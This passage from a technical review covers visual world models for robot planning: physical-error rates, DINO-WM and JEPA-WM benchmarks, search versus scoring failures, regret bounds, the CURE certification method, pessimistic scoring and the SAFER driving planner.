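Some researchers expect larger models and more video to remove these errors. Motamed and colleagues summarise their argument that a model has to know how objects move, and that they fall down, not up, to predict the next frame. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) points to Google's Veo 3, which can generate a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. But one good clip is weak evidence that a model has learned physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model learned the physics or just followed the prompt.

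Kang and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence that more varied data and larger models reduce physical errors without a change in method. In each scene of their second simulation, objects of four out of eight types, including balls, bars and jars, fell and collided. They trained models on some combinations of object types and tested them on ten others. When the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60, and from 600,000 videos to 6 million, the share of generated videos that were physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. With a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations, the share was 24%.

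Results from pretrained models suggest the same. The 64-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 scores higher than the 16-billion one on Physics-IQ Verified, and the commercial models in *PhyRubric* did many times better than the small open ones. But models from different developers also differ in their data and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Among the small models in *PhyRubric*, a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model passed 6.7% of the time and a 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX model passed 5.3%.

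Scale seems to reduce physical errors when the training data cover the objects and movements involved. Researchers disagree mainly about what happens outside that coverage, where Kang and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size or data. A planner given an unusual goal may well search among actions that are rare in any collection of video. For example, people seldom upload footage of a gripper closing two centimetres short of a cup. Developers may still have to record such failures on the robot, as Amigo and colleagues did when their humanoid's policy made a box teleport into its hand in the generated video.

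## Search failures and scoring failures in visual planners

A planner can fail because its world model mispredicted the result of an action, as in the clips of the last section. It can also fail with an accurate model if the search never tried an action that works. More search might fix the second problem, but a model that mispredicts needs better training or data. Jia and colleagues devised a test to distinguish the two failures and ran it on latent world models in four simulated environments. Most of those models follow the design of DINO-WM, which GVP-WM used to turn generated videos into feasible plans.

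### DINO-WM and the models that followed

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds a latent world model on DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder. The encoder stays frozen and turns each frame into a grid of patches, with 384 numbers per patch. A predictor with about 19 million parameters predicts the next grid from recent frames and actions. It is trained on recorded episodes, without rewards or task descriptions. CEM then plans with the goal-image cost from the first section, applied to the patches.

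With replanning, this planner succeeded 90% of the time on Push-T, 92% at moving a two-jointed arm into a given pose, and 96% on Wall, where a dot must pass through a door into another room. DreamerV3, an earlier world model, solved Wall every time but Push-T only 30% of the time when trained without the rewards it normally learns from. The planner's success on Push-T fell to 44% when Zhou and colleagues gave its predictor a single summary of each image from the same encoder instead of separate patches.

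The amount of data mattered even more. With 200 recordings the planner solved 8% of Push-T tasks, and with 18,500 it solved 92%. On block shapes that weren't in the training data, it succeeded 34% of the time. Zhou and colleagues list as limitations the need for recordings that cover enough states and actions, and the need for action labels, which internet video lacks.

Terver and colleagues call models of this kind JEPA-WMs and varied their parts one at a time. Image encoders from the DINO family led to better plans than the V-JEPA video encoders, probably because they keep more detail about where objects are. Larger models helped on real-robot recordings but not in simple simulations. The best combination raised success on Wall from DINO-WM's 64% to 79%, and on Push-T from 66% to 70%. (These scores aren't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 90%, because the Push-T goals were 30 steps away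 instead of 25 and the disc executed each plan without replanning.)

CEM was the study's best planner overall, but its success depended heavily on settings such as how many samples it keeps per round. Nevergrad, a library of general-purpose optimisers, needed no such tuning and did as well as CEM with the models trained on real-robot data. It did clearly worse on Push-T and the two navigation tasks, where CEM settled faster on a precise sequence of actions.

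The study also found that a model can produce faithful rollouts and still plan badly. One example came from a bug in the code behind V-JEPA 2-AC's published results. The two-step loss was meant to prepare the predictor for rollouts, but it instead trained it to output frame 2 again. After Terver and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained the model, its planner chose actions much closer to the recorded ones. Pictures decoded from the old and new models' rollouts looked about equally good, so a developer who checked only those pictures would have missed the problem.

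### Scoring a plan that works

Jia and colleagues' test needs a task with a known solution, which they made from demonstrations:

1. Take 30 simulator steps from a recording. The state at the start becomes the start of the task, and the final frame becomes the goal image. The recorded actions are then a known solution.
2. Let CEM plan as usual, and execute its plan.
3. If the plan fails, use the same world model and the same formula to compute the cost of the recorded actions.
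4. Compare that cost with the lowest cost among the candidates that CEM tried.

If the known solution has the lower cost, the planner would have chosen it if it had tried it, so this is a search failure. Otherwise it is a scoring failure, because another candidate's predicted outcome looked at least as good. The hard shove in the first section's example is a scoring failure. It won because the model underestimated how far the block would slide. Machine translation researchers similarly check whether a translation program gives a correct translation a better score than its own output.

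The models were the DINO-WM and the improved JEPA-WM that Terver and colleagues released, plus V-JEPA 2-AC in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens.

| Environment | Model | Failed tasks | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, from training recordings | DINO-WM | 20 of 64 | 17 |
| Push-T, from other recordings | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| Push-T, from other recordings | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
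| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Meta-World | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Meta-World | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

In one Push-T task, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091, while the best of 900 recorded candidates had a cost of 0.33. The model's predictions ranked the solution above these candidates, but CEM had converged on a worse group of plans.

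Jia and colleagues checked this on the 64 tasks from training recordings by executing 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidates per task in the simulator. Only three of the 20 failed tasks had a working candidate among those 900, and they were the same three that the test had labelled scoring failures. Choosing better among these candidates couldn't have helped with the other 17.

The RoboCasa results are weaker evidence than the others because an arm that stayed still solved 69 of the 90 tasks. Most of the tasks therefore tested little more than whether the planner could avoid making things worse or move the hand a few centimetres.

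### The door that stayed half open

On Meta-World, the cost might have been a bad measure of success. To test this, Jia and colleagues executed several plans for each task, encoded the simulator's final image, and used that encoding in the cost formula instead of the model's prediction, which removed prediction error from the cost.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is used here to compare the two costs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.94 when the cost was computed on real outcomes and 0.54 when it was computed on predictions. The distance to the goal image was therefore a good measure of success on these short tasks, but errors in the predictions made it almost useless.

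When comparing a successful plan with a failed plan for the same task, the predicted cost was lower for the successful plan only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance. The real-outcome cost was lower for the successful plan 98% of the time. CEM searches for plans with low predicted costs, so its failed plans tend to have the lowest predicted costs.

In one task, the arm has to open a door. DINO-WM predicted the outcome of the best-scoring plan CEM found, and the image decoded from that prediction shows the door open as in the goal image, with the hand at its edge. When the arm executed the plan, the door stayed half open.

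| Plan | Predicted cost | Real-outcome cost |
|---|---|---|
| CEM's cheapest plan | 0.79 | 1.67 |
| Known solution | 1.00 | 0 |

The model made the bad plan look better than it was and the good plan look worse. Even if CEM had tried the known solution, it would still have chosen the plan that leaves the door half open.

The models trained on real-robot recordings did no better in RoboCasa. On separate development tasks, DINO-WM's AUROC for ranking recorded action sequences was 0.89 using actual outcomes and 0.55 using predicted ones. For V-JEPA 2-AC, tested on only eight tasks, the figures were 0.97 and 0.38. These models were trained on video of real kitchens and laboratories, so the switch to simulated images may have caused some of the error.

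### How the number of candidates affects the choice

Suppose a planner scores N candidates, and the predicted cost of each is its real-outcome cost r plus a prediction error ε, as in the first section. Let b be the candidate that is really best and p the one the planner picks. The planner picks p because its predicted cost is no higher than b's:

r(p) + ε(p) ≤ r(b) + ε(b)

Rearranging this gives a limit on the regret:

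r(p) − r(b) ≤ ε(b) − ε(p)

So the regret can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates, which tends to grow with their number. Jia and colleagues use a standard result on the maximum of N random numbers to obtain

expected regret ≤ 2σ√(2 ln N)

The result assumes that the errors average zero, are independent of the real costs, and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It also assumes that the list of candidates was fixed without reference to the errors. (Under these assumptions the factor of 2 is unnecessary, since the error of the best candidate averages zero.)

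The number of candidates has a surprisingly small effect. The table uses the counts from three planners. The Cosmos planner in Meta's robot tests samples 80 candidates per round, V-JEPA 2-AC samples 800 per round, and the Push-T planner tries 9,000 in total.

| Candidates | √(2 ln N) | Limit on expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.96 | 5.9σ |
| 800 | 3.66 | 7.3σ |
| 9,000 | 4.27 | 8.5σ |

Increasing the number of candidates from 80 to 9,000 raises the limit by 44%. Halving the model's errors halves the limit, while a planner with 9,000 candidates would have to cut that number to about ten to get the same reduction. Developers should therefore worry more about the size of the model's errors (σ) than about the number of candidates (N).

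Only error that differs between candidates counts towards σ. In Meta-World, about half of the squared error was common to all the recorded action sequences the model scored for a task. In RoboCasa, the typical share was 64%.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that searching more does harm. Extra candidates may include better plans, which the planner will find if the model's errors are small. Harm is likely when the extra candidates are both worse and harder to predict. In an invented example, a familiar plan has a real cost of 1, which the model predicts exactly. Unfamiliar plans have a real cost of 3, and the errors in their predicted costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An unfamiliar plan beats the familiar one if the model underestimates its cost by more than 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one unfamiliar plan wins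 is 21% if the search tries ten of them and 90% if it tries a hundred.

CEM fits the assumptions only roughly. After the first round, it samples around the plans with the lowest predicted costs, so the errors influence which candidates it tries next. If the model underestimates the cost of one kind of movement, CEM will try many more movements of that kind. But the late samples closely resemble one another and probably have similar errors, so 9,000 candidates provide fewer than 9,000 independent chances of a mistake. Real errors also tend to grow as actions get further from the training data, and they don't average zero. In Meta-World, DINO-WM typically overestimated the cost of the demonstration nearest to a task by 0.23, but underestimated the cost of CEM's lowest-cost plan by 0.29.

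### Searching four times as much

The formula doesn't determine how a larger search will perform, so Jia and colleagues tested one by raising CEM's samples per round from 300 to 1,200. On Push-T, where most failures were search failures, the number of tasks solved out of 96 rose from 62 to 70 for DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 for JEPA-WM.

With either model, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 Meta-World tasks, but the real-outcome costs didn't show the same improvement. With DINO-WM, the typical real-outcome cost rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, and the number of solved tasks fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, the number of solved tasks rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

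Before measuring real costs, Jia and colleagues expected that improvements in predicted cost would carry over to real cost on Push-T but not on Meta-World. For DINO-WM, the correlation between changes in predicted and real cost was 0.51 on Push-T and −0.10 on Meta-World. For JEPA-WM, the correlations were 0.24 and −0.02, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

A larger CEM run also samples different regions, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of candidates. A separate analysis used a fixed set of 30 demonstrations per Meta-World task and let DINO-WM choose among random subsets of it.

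| Demonstrations to choose from | Model's choice succeeds | Choice by real-outcome cost succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 54% | 68% | 77% |
| 30 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

With 30 demonstrations to choose from, nearly every task had a solution among them, but the model's choice was only slightly better than picking one at random. Going from one demonstration to 30 lowered success from 42% to 32% in the one-third of tasks where the model ranked demonstrations least accurately, and raised it from 47% to 63% in the one-third where it ranked them most accurately.

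Searching less doesn't help either. DINO-WM solved 13 of 28 Meta-World development tasks with 300 samples per round but 9 with 30, and all its failures with 30 were still scoring failures. A search of 450 candidates was enough to find plans that scored better than the known solution but didn't work.

### Planning from demonstrations

Demonstrations can repair search failures by supplying better candidates. Jia and colleagues stored every 30-step stretch of the training recordings, which gave 893,345 stretches for Push-T. For a new task, their program retrieves the stretches that start nearest to the robot's current position and end nearest to its goal position. They used the retrieved stretches in several ways, without training anything.

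The simplest method was to add 100 retrieved demonstration segments to CEM's last round of candidates and select the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. On the 96 Push-T tasks, DINO-WM then solved 78 instead of 62, and JEPA-WM solved 82 instead of 68. Both still solved every task they had solved with CEM alone. All 30 newly solved tasks had been search failures, and none of the ten scoring failures was repaired, which is good evidence that the labels reflect a real difference. In Meta-World, demonstrations were almost never selected because CEM's own candidates had lower predicted costs.

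Another method puts 100 demonstrations into CEM's first round in place of random samples. The third method does not use the world model. It averages the actions of the 30 nearest demonstrations, step by step, and executes the result.

| Environment | Tasks | Model | Search started from demonstrations | Average of 30 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96 | DINO-WM | 80 | 44 |
| Push-T | 96 | JEPA-WM | 79 | 44 |
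| Wall | 64 | DINO-WM | 59 | 3 |
| Meta-World | 168 | DINO-WM | 100 | 127 |
| Meta-World | 168 | JEPA-WM | 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa | 90 | DINO-WM | 77 | 88 |
| RoboCasa | 90 | V-JEPA 2-AC | 77 | 88 |

Averaging works when the demonstrations scatter around a good plan. Suppose each one misses the target by a shared offset b plus an independent random deviation with variance s². A demonstration picked at random then has an expected squared error of b² + s², and the average of 30 has b² + s²/30. With an offset of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, averaging reduces the expected squared error from 10 cm² to 1.3 cm².

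Averaging the demonstrations fails badly when each one succeeds in a way that is incompatible with the others. On Wall, the demonstrations pass through the door at different times, so their average runs into the wall. On Push-T, averaging blurs the moment of contact with the block.

The Meta-World comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the search and the average used different sets of demonstrations. When Jia and colleagues gave every method the same 30, averaging again solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using the single demonstration that the model scored highest solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, while using the nearest demonstration solved 93. So choosing by the model's scores didn't help here, even when the only candidates were demonstrated movements.

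Averaging requires the hand's goal position as a number, which a goal image doesn't provide. When the program retrieved demonstrations by starting position alone, the average solved 13 tasks instead of 127. Having the goal position also explains most of averaging's advantage over a search started from demonstrations. That search often put the object in the right place but left the hand more than 5 cm from its goal. When only the object's position counted, the two methods did about equally well, though averaging still clearly beat the model's choice among the same 30 demonstrations.

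A small policy trained on the same demonstrations solved 128 of the 168 tasks, about as many as averaging did. The planner therefore had no advantage over imitation where the world model misjudged actions. Both methods also limit the choice of goals considerably, because they need recorded demonstrations of similar movements.

Better predictions are the more general remedy for scoring failures. In RoboCasa, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the predictors on half of the 14 available demonstrations and tested them on tasks from the other half, then swapped the halves. Out of 90 tasks, ordinary CEM solved 82 with DINO-WM, up from 75, and 84 with V-JEPA 2-AC, up from 80. The gains are modest, but they took only a few minutes of robot recordings.

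### Making the model worse on purpose

The environments in these tests differ in many ways, so the failure type might depend mostly on the environment rather than on prediction errors. To check, Jia and colleagues kept Push-T and its planner the same and degraded only the predictor, by storing its weights with fewer bits. They measured the failure types on 32 development tasks, then tested both uses of demonstrations on 96 new ones.

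| Bits per weight | DINO-WM: failures that are scoring failures | DINO-WM: solved from demonstrations | JEPA-WM: failures that are scoring failures | JEPA-WM: solved from demonstrations | Solved by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full precision) | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 | 53 |
| 6 | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 | 53 |
| 5 | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 | 53 |
| 4 | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 | 53 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 | 53 |

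"Solved from demonstrations" means that CEM started its search from the demonstrations. As the predictions got worse, scoring failures replaced search failures, and a search that had beaten averaging by a wide margin stopped working. Averaging was unaffected because it doesn't use the model. This is strong evidence that prediction errors determine the failure type, although rounding the weights may produce different errors from those a model makes on unfamiliar actions.

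Compression to six bits severely impaired planning with DINO-WM, while JEPA-WM lost no performance until four bits. Developers often compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware.

The failure type doesn't fully determine which method to use. JEPA-WM at four bits failed mostly because of scoring, but rarely enough that starting the search from demonstrations still beat averaging. Jia and colleagues therefore fixed a rule in advance that also accounts for how often each method fails. Across the ten combinations of model and precision, the rule solved 678 of 960 tasks, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always searching. But comparing the success rates of CEM and averaging on the development tasks would have led to the same choices, so a developer who only wants to know which method works better can try both without testing why the planner fails.

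### Goals without a known solution

The test requires a solution for every task it diagnoses, and a user who supplies a new goal image usually doesn't have one. A developer can run it on recorded goals, but the result may not carry over to other goals, even ones of the same kind placed further away. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on Push-T, scoring failures rose from 3 of DINO-WM's 20 failures to 13 of 25, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures. Demonstrations also helped less at that distance, and the nearest demonstration solved only one of 32 tasks.

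A search failure means the planner would have chosen the known solution if the search had tried it, but a larger search might still miss it. In a scoring failure, the search may also have missed other good plans. The labels could depend on which known solution the test uses, but almost all of them stayed the same when Jia and colleagues replaced the known solutions with other successful plans.

All the experiments took place in simulation, and the search failures come from two simple two-dimensional tasks. The tasks were also short, at 15 or 30 simulator steps. Meta-World's usual goals are 100 steps away, beyond the end of the rollout, where distance to the goal is a poor guide even with perfect predictions. Jia and colleagues found no way of using demonstrations that helped with these goals. Most plans also ran to the end without a new camera image, so the results give little evidence of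 how often replanning would have corrected a bad choice. With replanning, adding demonstrations to the candidates raised success on Push-T from 50 to 62 of 65 tasks. On Meta-World's usual goals, DINO-WM solved 12 of 56 tasks with or without them.

A developer could run the known-solution test on a real robot, since scoring a recorded plan takes only a start image, a goal image and the recorded actions. Checking the labels would be much harder outside a simulator, because it requires executing hundreds of alternatives from the same starting state. For a goal nobody has demonstrated, the developer needs other evidence that the model can rank the actions in question, such as the support-based certificates in the next section.

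## CURE: testing whether a model can be trusted to choose actions

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim and colleagues compare two versions of a video world model on a task where a robot arm must move its red tip to a target. The first generates the sharp clip mentioned earlier, in which the tip reaches the target although the real tip misses. The second generates a blurred clip with a faint duplicate of the arm, yet the action chosen from it is the best one available.

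The planner uses only the position of the tip, so blur does no harm if the tip is in the right place. The sharp clip shows no sign of its error, so Kim and colleagues look for evidence in the training data. Their method, CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), estimates whether a planner can rely on the model's comparisons between actions and specifies what to do if it can't.

### A bound on regret

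CURE rates outcomes by their utility, which works like a cost except that higher is better. This bound limits a planner's average regret:

regret ≤ ε · ‖w₍best₎ − w₍planner₎‖ + average of [û(best action) − û(planner's action)]

Here û is the utility the model predicts, and ε is the typical error in û over the recorded clips. It leaves out any error that all actions in a scene share. The weight w compares a planner's habits with the recordings:

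w(x, a) = (how often the planner takes action a in scene x) / (how often the recordings show a in x)

The double bars stand for the root-mean-square over the recordings. The whole expression measures how far the planner is from an ideal planner, and it grows when the two differ on actions that the recordings rarely show.

A made-up example shows why the bound multiplies the error by this distance. Suppose the model's prediction is off by 1 for an action that appears in 1% of the recordings, and exact for everything else. The root-mean-square error over all the recordings is only √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. But a planner that always takes this action gives it a weight of 100, and the root-mean-square of the planner's weights is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. Multiplying the two gives 1, which is the model's error on the action the planner takes.

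The last term is the predicted utility that the planner gives up by not always taking the best action. Kim and colleagues' main planner gives up some on purpose:

probability of action a ∝ (how often the recordings show a) × exp(û(x, a)/β)

With a small β, it nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted utility. With a large β, it imitates the recordings.

### The certificate

Nobody knows the best action in advance, so a developer can't compute this bound. Kim and colleagues instead compare the planner with a simpler rival that takes the same action b in every scene:

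certificate(b) = predicted advantage over b − ε · ‖w₍b₎ − w₍planner₎‖

CURE estimates ε on clips held back from training, by comparing the utility of the real outcome with the predicted utility. The model passes if the certificate is above −τ for every action b on the list, where τ is a small tolerance.

In an invented example, the model predicts that the planner will beat b by 0.20, and ε is 0.10.

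| Distance between planner and b | Certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.20 − 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.05 | passes |
| 4 | 0.20 − 0.10 × 4 = −0.20 | fails, if τ is below 0.20 |

The predicted advantage and the error are the same in both rows. A distance of 4 could arise if the planner always takes an action found in half the recordings, while b appears in about 7% of them. The planner may still be right to avoid b, but the recordings contain too little evidence to confirm that.

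A planner that beats every fixed action may still choose badly in many scenes, because a fixed action can be easy to beat. If the wind varies, for example, any fixed kick of a ball will often miss. Kim and colleagues therefore also compute the certificate for single scenes, comparing the planner's choice only with the alternatives in that scene that the recordings cover.

### Upweight, explore or roll out

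CURE first trains three versions of the world model and tests whether each can be certified. The standard version weights all clips equally. The debiased version gives more weight to rarely recorded actions, as if every action had been recorded equally often. The retargeted version continues training from the debiased one, with more weight on the actions the planner tends to choose. If several versions pass, CURE keeps the one with the largest margin.

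The weights come from ADIGen, a method that Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*. Dividing by an estimated frequency is unstable, since mistaking 0.5% for 0.1% makes a weight five times too large. ADIGen instead trains a network to minimise

(average of w² over the recorded actions) − 2 × (average of w over the target actions)

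For each action, the loss is lowest when w equals the target frequency divided by the recorded frequency, so the network learns this ratio without dividing. But the target actions have to occur in the recordings, because otherwise there are no clips of them to weight.

That is when CURE calls for exploration, meaning new recordings. If no version passes and some actions lack support, CURE calculates how many clips each one is short:

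missing clips = n × [1/(number of actions × M) − recorded share of the action]

Here n is the number of clips and M is the largest weight CURE allows. With 10,000 clips, 20 actions and M = 10, each action needs 0.5% of the clips, or 50, so an action with 10 clips is 40 short. The robot then executes actions in proportion to these shortages, including some the model rates as poor. The developer then retrains the model and certifies it again.

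If a version passes, CURE checks in each scene whether the favoured action leads all others by more than 2ε. If it does, the robot acts. A smaller lead could disappear if the model were wrong by ε about each of the two actions, so CURE doubles the number of rollouts for the close rivals and adds candidates that have support. If a close rival lacks support, CURE calls for new recordings instead.

More rollouts help because a video diffusion model generates a different clip each time. With R rollouts per action, the expected squared error of the average utility is

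bias² + variance/R

Suppose an action's real utility is 0.5, but the utilities of the model's rollouts average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An estimate from one rollout has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the average of 16 rollouts has 0.09 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. The average of a thousand rollouts would be very close to 0.8, still 0.3 too high.

### Trusted and untrusted decisions

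Kim and colleagues used a video model with 28 million parameters, small enough to retrain many times. They tested it on a simulated ball kicked through gusts of wind (related to Kang and colleagues' physics test), an arm simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, and Language-Table, both in simulation and on real video. For the real videos, a separate model had to estimate the outcomes of actions the robot never took, so those results are less direct.

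In each task, the recordings mostly show a default action. Other actions make up 0.5% of the clips at low support, 5% at partial support and 25% at high support. Regret is scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

On simulated Language-Table, 22% of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. In the MuJoCo block-pushing task, the average regrets were 0.07 and 0.38. The certificate is therefore good at finding safe decisions, but a robot that acted only on certified ones would have to stop or choose some other way in most Language-Table scenes.

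Video quality was a poor guide to which decisions to trust. Kim and colleagues selected the 22% of decisions whose videos best matched the real ones by PSNR, the image measure used to test Genie 1. Those decisions had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest. Among the decisions of a single trained model, PSNR had almost no correlation with regret (−0.03), while the certificate's correlation was −0.40. That is only moderate, but it is the relevant figure for a developer who has one model and wants to know which of its choices to trust.

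The same pattern held for CogVideoX with 2 billion parameters, where regret was 0.016 for certified decisions and 0.245 for the others.

### Which repair worked

The table shows average regret over four tasks. At low support, CURE collected 300 new clips, and the other methods in the lower half of the table received the same clips.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
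| Standard model, no repair | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Upweighting only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| More rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| New clips only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Best of search, policy learning and world action models | 0.656 | 0.497 | 0.250 |
| Best pessimistic rule (ten world models) | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

New clips made the largest difference at low support, and the choice of clips also mattered. On simulated Language-Table, adding 300 clips chosen by CURE reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 clips from the original data source, or 300 clips of the actions the model was most uncertain about, reduced it only to 0.38. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions did almost as well as CURE's rule, probably because nearly every action lacked data.

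Upweighting was most useful at partial support. On simulated Language-Table, it reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting reduced regret further to 0.14. On the MuJoCo pushing task, upweighting made results worse at partial and high support, and CURE kept the standard version there.

Extra computation helped only where the data were adequate. At partial support, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 cut the retargeted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. At low support, the standard model's regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77. This resembles the difference Jia and colleagues found between search failures and scoring failures.

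Kim and colleagues report that CURE reduces regret by 10–25% relative to the best pessimistic rule, and by 41–64% relative to world action models, search and policy learning. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, because CURE used 16 rollouts per action and these baselines used four. With four rollouts, CURE's regret at high support rises to 0.121, nearly the same as the pessimistic rule's 0.127, although that rule needs ten world models. The world action baseline applies the decision rule of world action models to the same small video model, so its poor result is weak evidence about large systems like Cosmos Policy.

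### One action from a known list

CURE's planner chooses one action from a fixed set for the whole clip, and it needs a formula for the utility of the outcome. Most planners in the earlier sections choose a sequence of actions, and the certificate would be hard to extend to them.

Suppose the recordings show four moves equally often at every step. A planner that always takes one particular move has a root-mean-square weight of √4 = 2. For a planner that always takes one sequence of six moves, which appears once in 4,096 recordings, the weight is √4,096 = 64. Even with ε at 0.10, the certificate would subtract about 6.4, far more than any advantage a planner could have on this scale. A practical version would have to treat similar sequences as one action, or certify each step separately and account for how errors build up.

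### Pessimistic scoring

An older remedy leaves the model and data as they are and penalises uncertain predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

cautious reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty estimate usually comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data. Where the models disagree, the data probably don't determine the answer. The survey *World Models* explains that caution matters most when an agent learns from fixed recordings, because it can't gather new data to correct an optimistic mistake. *MOPO* (2020) introduced this penalty for training policies and proved that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the method to real robots.

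The penalty would have prevented the bad choice in the first section's example of three pushes. With the goal at the mark, the predicted costs of A, B and C were 1.2, 1.9 and 0.5, and the planner chose C, the hard shove. Suppose an ensemble's predictions differ by 0.1 cm for A and B and by 1.5 cm for C. Adding this disagreement to the costs gives 1.3, 2.0 and 2.0, so the planner chooses A, which is actually the best push.

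But an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its models share, and Kim and colleagues point out that generative models can give confident predictions far from their data. In their tests, pessimistic rules that used only one world model did slightly worse than the standard planner given the same clips. That planner already favours actions that are common in the recordings, so the penalty had less to correct.

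Ensembles of large video models take a lot of compute. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) avoids them by adding a small network to an already trained world model. The network predicts a heatmap of where a chosen point in the image might end up, and the planner scores actions using the whole heatmap instead of one predicted position.

### Reading the actions back

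Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that a model's own predictions often contain too little information to identify a bad plan. They ran CEM on DINO-WM's Wall task and executed its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. On problems that CEM had solved at some point, predicted cost was no better than chance at separating plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. The best of their novelty scores, which measure how unlike the training data a prediction looks, did only slightly better.

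Jia and colleagues had classified most DINO-WM failures on Wall as search failures. Both findings can hold for the same task, because CEM can replace a working plan with a failing one that has a lower predicted cost, yet never sample a demonstration whose predicted cost is lower still.

The remedy checks the planned actions against the predicted states. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement that would lead from one to the other. If the planned actions add up to a different movement, the planner adds a penalty. The network estimates only the total because each prediction covers five actions, and many combinations of five lead to the same place. On the Wall task, this raised the success rate after all 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the tests. Keeping every action within the range of the training data instead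 raised the success rate on Wall to 52% and lowered it on two other tasks.

### Errors that change a decision

CURE measures error in utility, so mistakes that don't affect the utility don't count. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how much this distinction matters, using a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers that describe the world affect the task, including the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a wandering object.

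CURE adds noise to the predictions of an otherwise perfect model. One version had errors only in the distractions, and the other had most of its harmful noise in the numbers that matter. Their total errors were almost identical, at 0.151 and 0.152, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with the first and 37% with the second. Across 55 models, success had a correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers alone.

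The planner in this experiment uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others couldn't have affected it. This makes the result a clean demonstration but weak evidence about planners that compare whole images or encodings, because a distraction can change how those planners score candidate plans.

In a second task, a colour that had been an irrelevant distraction showed which of two places was the goal and which was a trap. Wang and colleagues compared a model with errors in this colour to one with errors in another number that was still irrelevant. Both had succeeded 97% of the time on the first task. On the second, the model with errors in the colour fell to 82%, while the other model, whose total error was slightly larger, stayed at 97%.

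Average error can also hide failures on rare events. One network was trained on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included the agent picking up the key, and it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterward. Its average errors were small, but the planner never succeeded because the network's predictions ruled out every route through the door. Neither total error nor relevant error reliably ranked the seven trained networks in the study.

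### SAFER: learning from staged failures

Collecting missing data is harder when the missing actions are dangerous. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, train a planner for simulated driving, where recordings of good drivers contain few crashes. They ran 13 partly trained drivers in the CARLA simulator, added random errors to their steering and braking, and made a competent driver sometimes brake too late. The main data set contains 22 million time steps and more than 30,000 collisions. At every step, an expert driving program recorded the action it would have taken and its estimate of how good the situation was.

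The world model predicts an encoding of the next 1.6 seconds, and a separate output estimates the probability of a collision. Ten times a second, the planner scores 270 action sequences by

predicted reward + expert's value of the final state − 50 × collision risk

The car then drives for a million steps, and the model learns from the results. Qu and colleagues tested each stage on 76 routes. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other violations.

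| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 19.5 |
| Plans without the collision penalty | 0.62 | 20.6 |
| Plans with the collision penalty | 0.70 | 12.7 |
| Also learns from its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 |
| Also retrained on more staged failures | 0.80 | 5.5 |

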